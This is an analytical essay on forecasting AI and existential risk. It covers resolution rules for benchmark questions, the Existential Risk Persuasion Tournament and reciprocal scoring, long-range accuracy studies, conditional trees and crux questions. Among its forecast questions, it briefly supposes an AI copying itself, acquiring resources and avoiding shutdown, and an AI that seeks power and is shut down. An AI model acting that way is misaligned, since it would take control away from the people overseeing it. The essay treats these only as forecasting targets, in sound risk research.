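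Suppose that expert A from the earlier example had given 30, 60 and 90 as percentiles for this score, and that it was one of the twelve seeds. With 62.7% as the result, A's outcomes are (1, 5, 5, 1) and the statistical accuracy is 0.92. With 99.9%, they are (1, 5, 4, 2) and the accuracy is 0.45. The choice of harness would halve A's weight before the analyst rescales the weights. This rule would settle it, even if nobody had heard of the second harness when the question opened:

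> The result is the highest score that the ARC Prize Foundation has verified on the semi-private tasks by 31 December. If it publishes several scores for one model, only the score it recommends for comparing models counts.

### Writing rules that last

The 2025 survey's Cybench question shows the value of fixing a benchmark's version. The organisers knew that the tasks might change, so they tied the question to the 40 published in August 2024. The 2026 round takes a different approach to a question on AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, which the testing organisation METR measures with a suite of software tasks. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the question moves to a new suite if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. This keeps the question usable when the old tasks become too easy, but someone still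 has to judge what is comparable. METR did update its figures while Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was collecting forecasts of them.

Rules should also specify the number of attempts allowed. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's early score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts, and software engineers cannot usually check their work against the hidden tests. But Epoch AI's table gives 71.7% as the starting value after the announcement. With two starting values for the same question, some respondents may have thought the record was harder to beat than it was.

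Questions with good resolution rules can still fail to produce a result. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 111 AI questions on Metaculus, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The rest were still open or had no clear answer.

Someone must then decide the doubtful cases, and the decision can change the scores considerably. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its risk categories. Epoch AI later listed it as a yes. Without that question, the median forecasts on risk levels would have had a Brier score of 0.14 instead of 0.26. Steinhardt both made forecasts and judged the doubtful cases for MATH, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy". Lifland, who decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method for the 2025 survey, stayed anonymous on its leaderboard. If the scores will set experts' weights, it would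 be better to choose a judge who has made no forecasts and cannot see the experts' answers until the outcomes are final.

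## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the benchmark contests, people forecast AI progress over one to four years. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants forecast both the next few years and the chance of human extinction by 2100. Its organisers can therefore compare each participant's accuracy on resolved questions with their beliefs about unresolved ones. Anyone who hopes to weight experts on AI risk by their short-run scores needs this kind of comparison.

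### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote a post on the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Other institute posts reverse the numbers, but the experts' fields add up to 80: 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

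The experts were a skewed sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement already worried about AI. A reader quotes these figures from the full report in a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated the questions again before giving new individual forecasts. The process had four stages, and forecasts closed on 31 October. Participants debated 59 questions. The institute counts 172, presumably because many questions covered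 several dates between 2024 and 2100.

The organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. They hoped experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgement, and each group would learn from the other.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. In a comment on the announcement, one recalls that a single first forecast about pandemics took around 90 minutes and that feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive. Another reader cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. At those rates, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts were left at the end, so a panel that had started almost evenly split finished with nearly two superforecasters for every expert. An average over everyone who finished would lean towards the superforecasters'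 view because more of them stayed, whether or not they were more accurate. The institute avoids this by reporting a separate median for each group.

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years) at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general.

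Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Astral Codex Ten's review of the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, had treated convergence on good predictions as the point of the exercise. Some participants blame the format, describing fading motivation, hasty notes, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Others suspect that strong team identities made people stubborn. Users of the results still have to decide how much weight to give each side.

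### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can resolve in time. In the standard form, the organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two independent groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows. The organiser can calculate scores as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about the next century.

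The method relies on the truth being the most natural answer for people to agree on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. A forecaster who expects the other group to research a question carefully does best by researching it carefully as well.

People can also agree on bad answers. In an example from Karger and colleagues (2021), three forecasters say how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. Agreement on zero or 100 million is no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does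 serious modelling and expects such modelling to lead to the same number.

A short calculation shows when the method produces honest answers. Suppose a forecaster believes the true value is T and expects the other forecasts to average M. If being right matters to her with weight α and the prize with weight π, she chooses the forecast f that minimises

α(f − T)² + π(f − M)²,

which gives

f = (αT + πM) / (α + π).

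Karger and colleagues assume that every forecaster receives independent and unbiased information about the truth. A forecaster's best guess about the truth is then also her best guess about the others' average, so T equals M and she reports what she believes, however large the prize.

If she thinks that the others share an error, T and M differ. Suppose she believes an AI milestone has a 20% chance and expects the others to say 2%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as being right, her best forecast is (20 + 3 × 2)/4 = 6.5%. If only the prize matters, it is 2%. Reciprocal scoring then rewards her for repeating the error she has noticed. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem but answer that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. But those records come from questions about the following months, so they are weak evidence of whether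 such people share a bias when forecasting AI over decades.

Private information causes a similar problem. Someone who has read an untranslated article will ignore it in her forecast if she thinks the other group has not seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That works for a hard-to-find article but would not work for an AI company's unreleased results, which either several colleagues know or nobody does. The other two weaknesses that Karger and colleagues discuss are laziness and collusion between friends on opposite teams. Organisers can limit both by monitoring the discussion and keeping teams anonymous.

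### An experiment with short-term questions

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions they could resolve. On 4 and 5 June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave impossible answers. Participants gave five percentiles for the 30 June value of each of ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices.

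The team randomly assigned them to three groups. It promised $100 to the five people in the first group whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes, and $100 to the five in the second group whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. It drew five winners from the third group by lot. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives median errors in standard deviations above or below the lottery group's average.

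| Group | People | Error of the median forecast | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For median forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring on outcomes. But with standard errors of about 0.05 in each group, a true difference of up to 0.15 could have gone undetected, and that is most of the benefit of having any accuracy incentive. For the five percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse (p = 0.03), which matters for methods like the Classical Model that depend on percentiles.

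The experiment shows that people forecast more carefully when they expect a reciprocal score. But to weight experts by these scores, an analyst needs evidence that the people with the best scores are also the most accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with better reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but that the relationship is unclear on long-range ones. All the outcomes in the experiment were also less than four weeks away, which left little time for a shared misconception to cause a large error.

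In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted each other's, so they could earn the bonus without hiding their beliefs. Those who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. No outcomes were available in 2022, so this looked like a reason to favour the lower estimates.

However, part of that pattern may be an artifact of reciprocal scoring. People often assume that others think as they do. If the median forecast of some risk is 1%, someone who expects others to share their 0.5% estimate misses the median by half a percentage point, while someone who expects others to share their 20% estimate misses it by 19 points. People with low estimates would then get better reciprocal scores even if their estimates were no closer to the truth.

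### Thirty-eight outcomes

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. These questions concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

The AI outcomes surprised almost everyone. Three of the questions were about the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, which the earlier contests also used, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. A fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

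| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, as Steinhardt had expected from his comparison in 2023. The size of their lead depends on whether the outcomes are treated as independent. If they are, the chance of all four was about 1 in 500 according to the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters', which favours the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended on progress in language models. If an analyst treats them as a single surprise and uses each group's average probability, the ratio is only 2.5 to 1.

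The Olympiad question also shows that reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for reporting the group's forecast instead of their own belief. Measured against the group's 2.3%, a superforecaster who privately believed in a 20% chance of gold by then would have a squared error of 0.03 for reporting 20% and none for reporting 2.3%. Measured against the actual outcome, 20% does better, with a Brier score of 0.64 compared with 0.95 for 2.3%.

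On climate technology, both groups erred in the other direction, expecting faster progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Which group scores better therefore depends partly on the mix of AI and climate questions among the seeds.

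Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and the 57th percentile. An educated public sample, mostly college graduates from the United Kingdom and the United States, did worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

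The participants were more accurate than the public, but individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap in accuracy between the groups. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

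### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute then compared each participant's score on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. For every risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term risk assessments are most credible.

Using the reciprocal scores as weights in 2022 would have lowered the combined estimates. Three years later, the first outcomes neither supported that adjustment nor showed it was wrong. The lack of support is a reason to be careful with early substitutes for accuracy.

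Weighting the two groups by their accuracy on the 38 outcomes would change the combined extinction forecast only slightly. The groups' medians are 6% and 1%, which average 3.5% with equal weights. If an analyst weighted the groups 57:43 because of the 0.18 gap, the average would be 3.9% or 3.2%, depending on which group scored better. The method of averaging matters at least as much. With equal weights, averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities gives 2.5%.

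A correlation near zero in this sample does not mean that short-run skill is unrelated to beliefs about 2100. When the true correlation is zero, the standard error with n people is about

1/√(n − 1),

or 0.077 for 169 people. Any observed correlation between −0.15 and 0.15 is then compatible with pure chance at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant result, the true correlation would have to be about 0.21. If one counts only the 111 or so people who stayed to the end, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.19, and among the 32 AI specialists alone it is 0.35.

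Noise in the measurements makes a real link harder to find:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ · R₂).

Here R₁ is the reliability of the accuracy scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects lasting differences between people, and R₂ is the reliability of the risk estimates. In the successor to the intelligence tournament, volunteers' scores in the two halves of a season correlated at about 0.4. If R₁ is 0.4 and R₂ is 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.16, barely above the threshold.

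R₁ could well be lower than 0.4, because questions about unlikely events are a weak test of skill unless the events happen. Suppose one person gives every such event a 1% chance, another gives 5%, and none of them occurs. Each question then favours the first person by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. It would take 73 such questions to favour that person by 20 to 1, but the tournament had only 38 resolved questions of all kinds.

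The estimates for 2100 are also noisy. In the public survey, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee commenting on the announcement expects a smaller effect on tournament participants, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had already formed considered views. Nobody tested this, and even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

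The makeup of the panel may also have weakened the correlation between accuracy and risk beliefs. Half the participants were selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, so the panel contained few poor forecasters, and a correlation is harder to see when nearly everyone is fairly accurate.

The AI questions, which matter most for AI risk, were few, and all four benchmark and Olympiad results showed faster progress than people expected. Anyone who habitually expects fast AI progress would have done well on these questions, with or without good judgement. If participants who worry about AI had scored higher on them, it might have been partly because they expect fast progress, which is one of the reasons they worry. A test of skill would also need questions where AI progress fell short of expectations, so that people who always expect more progress lose points.

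The result shows only that accurate participants disagreed about 2100 much as the others did. It doesn't show that accurate forecasters are wrong about 2100, or that all estimates are equally good. Someone who gave extinction a 0.1% chance and someone who gave it 10% cannot both be well calibrated on the same evidence, but we can't tell from the 38 outcomes which of them to believe.

There is little evidence from outside the tournament. A reader of the announcement points out that Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd, which have strong recent records, give AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average superforecaster does. The reader admits that the sample is tiny and that the forecasters in it influence one another.

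### Forecasts over 25 years

The institute says nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods before. Direct evidence about long horizons has to come from forecasts recorded decades ago. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

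The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the topic. In 1997 this gave 11 experts on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders. The Brier scores in the table are averages over all three horizons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the change came within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Brier score of experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Brier score of others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
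| Rise in the score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Forecasts on both topics were less accurate over longer periods. Going from 5 to 25 years added about 0.04 to the score for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders. Some of this rise occurred because the questions were harder over 25 years, when more changes happen and outcomes are less one-sided. Someone who knew that 9 of the 40 possible border changes would happen within 25 years, and gave each one a probability of 9/40, would have scored 0.17. The forecasters scored about 0.15, so they still had some skill at 25 years.

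The results for nuclear weapons partly support using near-term seeds. Experts had a small lead at five years, and over longer periods they beat both the no-change rule and a rule that used the actual frequency of change. On borders, where expertise gave no advantage, accuracy fell faster. This suggests that people who know what drives a slow process can keep an advantage for decades.

The sample is very small, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the forecast horizons overlap. Pakistan's 1998 tests counted for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who had singled out Pakistan got credit three times. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. AI has recently changed much faster than borders do, so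 accuracy may fall more quickly for AI forecasts.

In 1997 they also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers of the people they classed as proliferation experts and of the other respondents.

| Horizon | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

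Nobody used one by 2022, so the experts scored better on the first two rows. The two groups gave almost the same answers for 2047 and 2097, and Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more accurate cannot reduce uncertainty about those dates. The XPT had the same problem with a larger panel and shorter questions.

The experts' lead on nuclear war also depends on no one having used a nuclear weapon. If someone had used one within the first ten years, the experts' Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, in which a forecaster who gave probability f to an event that happens receives −ln f. For such an event, saying 1% instead of 5% raises the Brier score only from 0.90 to 0.98, but raises the logarithmic score from 3.0 to 4.6. The logarithmic score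 thus penalizes very low probabilities more heavily if a catastrophe happens, but while none happens, it still can't be used to distinguish the people who gave them from other forecasters.

These forecasts could be checked for consistency on the first day. The experts gave a 5% chance in 10 years and a 40% chance in 100 years, which is consistent with a constant risk, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. The others gave 13% in 10 years and 42% in 100 years, but a constant risk of 13% per decade implies about 75% in 100 years. The comparison is rough, since it uses group averages and the risk might really fall over time. But across the questions on nuclear weapons and borders, the proliferation experts' answers were also closest to what a constant risk implies. The organizers of an AI panel could ask for probabilities at several dates and run the same check before any outcome is known.

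### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The institute plans to compare accuracy on the 2024, 2030 and 2050 questions, using the existing forecasts. Participants last changed their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many have surely changed their minds about AI since, so the 2030 outcomes will test what they believed in 2022.

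Some of these questions concern AI's effects on the economy, such as how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, and how much of US output comes from software and information services. These are closer to the consequences that matter for AI risk than benchmark scores are. Other questions concern global temperature, hydrogen costs, deadly epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons.

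Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the outcome favours the experts by 9 to 1, though it would depend on one person's judgement of what counts as AGI. If he does not, it favours the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or 1.09 to 1, which would do little to resolve their dispute.

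The new outcomes should show whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. If they were not, there would be little reason to expect their skill to extend to 2100. The extra questions will also make the accuracy scores more reliable. If 38 questions give a reliability of 0.4, another 38 of similar quality would raise it to 0.57. The true correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example would then appear as 0.19 instead of 0.16. That is further above 0.15, the smallest correlation distinguishable from chance with 169 people, but still below the 0.21 the institute would need for a good chance of detecting it.

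## Choosing near-term events that bear on AI risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the first 38 outcomes was almost unrelated to beliefs about 2100. Some of those outcomes, such as the price of hydrogen, have little to do with extinction, so better-chosen questions might have been more informative. A few months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasts that resolve next year can be scored clearly but may be poor evidence about the long-run risk, while the most relevant questions, those about the risk itself, resolve too late to be useful.

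### Clusters and trees

One of their remedies is to ask about a cluster of early signs. In 2015 experts nominated three signs for a scenario in which rapid AI progress disrupts white-collar work by about 2040, looking for signs that would correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with one another. Several such signs are less noisy than one, and they make it less likely that a single strong model will decide a dozen benchmark questions at once. Experts have to choose the signs by judgement, because nobody can calculate a correlation with something that has not happened. Karger and colleagues admit that no one yet knows how fast the link between early signs and later outcomes fades.

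A conditional tree makes the supposed links explicit. It starts with a near-term event and shows the probability of later events if that event happens and if it does not. In one illustration, the first event is an AI system scoring above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. The chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if that happens and 10% if it does not. Further branches lead to an AI catastrophe by 2070. For contrast, another tree starts with the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, and the chance of fast growth is 15% on both of its branches.

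They propose to compare first events by an evidence ratio:

|mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation within the two branches).

Here A is the first event, X is a later one, the means and standard deviations are across forecasters, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If forecasters' answers had a standard deviation of ten percentage points on each branch, the ratio would be about 3.5 for the programming test and zero for the baseball result.

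A panel that shares a mistaken theory can score well on this ratio, because the ratio rises when forecasters agree within a branch. The ratio also doesn't account for how likely the first event is. Karger and colleagues therefore say that a useful sign needs a reasonable chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the risk of extinction far more than a naval skirmish in the South China Sea, but they consider the skirmish at least a thousand times more likely.

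### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional trees on AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would change this estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070. They also said what their estimate would become if each event happened. The team promised $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

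Question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution rules. One idea was that AI systems might start shutting people out of ordinary life. The resulting question resolves yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

The value of a question depends on how much its answer would change the estimate, and on how likely each answer is. Suppose an expert gives event C a 20% chance by 2030. She puts the chance of catastrophe, U, at 10% if C happens and 2% if it does not. Her overall estimate must then be

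P(U) = P(C)·P(U|C) + P(not C)·P(U|not C) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036,

or 3.6%. If C happens, her estimate rises to 10%. If 2030 passes without it, her estimate falls to 2%.

McCaslin and colleagues measure the share of her uncertainty about U that the answer to C would remove on average. A standard measure of the uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

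which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest at 50%. The share that C removes is

1 − [P(C)·H(P(U|C)) + P(not C)·H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U)).

In the example, learning whether C happens is worth, on average, only 7.5% as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, even though C would nearly triple her estimate. If she gave C a 1% chance instead of 20%, the share would be 0.8%.

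Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the team used their answers to help choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list, while 11 specialists answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% and the specialists at 16.8%. For some of the questions, the table shows the average share of uncertainty that learning the answer would remove.

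| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel or the like | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
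| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Investment in AI is high, and safety is difficult and politically neglected | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned (reliably acting as people intend) | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The specialists' two most informative questions resolve in 2070. Their best question for 2030 removes less than a tenth as much uncertainty as their best question for 2070. The superforecasters' answers show no such pattern, since their questions for 2030 removed 1.2% of the uncertainty on average and their later ones removed 1.5%.

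These rankings are fragile because only four to eight people answered each question. One superforecaster accounts for most of the value of the question about AI shutting people out. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so the question removes 25% of their uncertainty. Without that answer, the superforecasters' average reduction in uncertainty would be about 0.5% instead of 3.6%.

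The team also compared its questions with popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Part of that advantage was to be expected, because the same eight superforecasters had helped filter the interview questions, while the team picked the others by popularity.

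Guessing what specialists would find informative was difficult. For the first filter, the team asked five colleagues who knew the specialists' views well to stand in for them. A question that the team picked at random from the bottom half of the rankings, about AI systems buying goods on their own, later came second among the specialists' questions for 2030. Designers who want indicators that matter to a panel should probably ask the panel.

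The same outcome can also move people's risk estimates in opposite directions. If no capable and aligned AI exists by 2070, the specialists would on average multiply their estimates by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome as a sign that highly capable AI did not exist at all.

### Two camps and the year 2030

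A second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), looked for near-term events that would bring opposing camps closer together. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others. The eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions also took part, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

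For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the stronger response to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. In a survey, each side could summarise the other's arguments reasonably well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement.

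The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, or events that would change people's estimates, and the organisers collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. The best crux for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the concerned camp was whether METR or a similar testing organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned camp would be reassured if years of further progress passed without one.

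Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. The effect of resolving a whole cluster of cruxes is unknown, because the participants did not say how they would respond to several at once. Some popular topics were less informative. Learning whether US growth averages more than 4% until 2030, or whether AI can write academic articles and popular apps on its own, would hardly change the median estimate in either camp.

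This is partly a matter of arithmetic. An expert's estimate today should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. An expert whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1% or more, since 10% × 1% is already 0.1%.

The camps also disagree mostly about timing. When asked about several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned camp's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If nothing dramatic had happened by 2030, that would be compatible with both dates.

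One of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own trusted peers would change their minds. These peers were superforecasters for the sceptics and respected alignment researchers for the concerned. An organiser can resolve such questions with a survey, but they make poor seed questions because they share the weaknesses of reciprocal scoring.

### A virology test that models passed early

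One of the near-term events in a 2025 study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute happened within months. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change in 13 scenarios for the abilities of language models. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results.

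One scenario was that a model would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with experiments. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if a model did this by early 2026. Most participants did not expect it until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

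If the experts had updated as they said they would, their median risk estimate should have risen about fivefold. A later survey gives some reason to doubt that it did. Some months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts for the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused at least $1 trillion in damage. This is only an indirect test, because the two panels were different and the second may have known about new safeguards. Still, it suggests that a designer should ask the same people again after an event instead of assuming that they have moved to the estimates they gave in advance.

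An expert's conditional estimate depends on which safeguards are in place. In another of the 2025 scenarios, AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### Two uses of one outcome

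The virology result can be used to score the experts, and it is also evidence that should change their risk estimates. Most of them predicted it at least five years too late, which is a reason to trust this panel's forecasts of AI progress less. But by the panel's own answers, the result is also a reason to worry more about AI risk.

An event can be used to score experts against one another only if they gave it different probabilities, and it can change the target estimate only if P(U|C) differs from P(U|not C). A baseball result could distinguish good baseball forecasters from bad ones without changing anyone's estimate of AI risk. If everyone on a panel gives C a 20% chance, C's occurrence can triple the panel's estimate without showing who is the better forecaster.

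On average, the superforecasters gave a 16% chance that AI would shut people out of ordinary life, and the specialists gave 37%. If it happens, the outcome favours the specialists by 2.3 to 1, and if it does not, it favours the superforecasters by 1.3 to 1. Either outcome would also change people's risk estimates.

Conditional estimates need careful wording because, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, people can read "if C happens" in two ways. They can consider only the effect of C, with everything else unchanged, or they can consider everything they would infer from learning that C had happened. A strict new AI law might itself reduce the risk, but its passage might also mean that something alarming had persuaded legislators to act. The formula for P(U) requires the second reading, and experts should know this before they answer.

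### Counting the same news twice

A problem arises when an analyst uses one outcome for both purposes. For example, experts A and B might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if C happens and 2% if it does not, while A gives C a 60% chance and B gives it 20%. A's overall estimate is then 6.8% and B's is 3.6%, so the panel's estimate with equal weights is 5.2%.

C then happens. The analyst rewards A for foreseeing it by weighting the experts 3:1, in proportion to the probabilities they gave C.

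| What the analyst does after C happens | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old answers and equal weights | 5.2% |
| Keeps the old answers, weights them 3:1 | 6.0% |
| Uses the answers given for C, equal weights | 10% |
| Uses the answers given for C, weights them 3:1 | 10% |
| Weights the old answers 3:1, then multiplies by the panel's rise | 11.5% |

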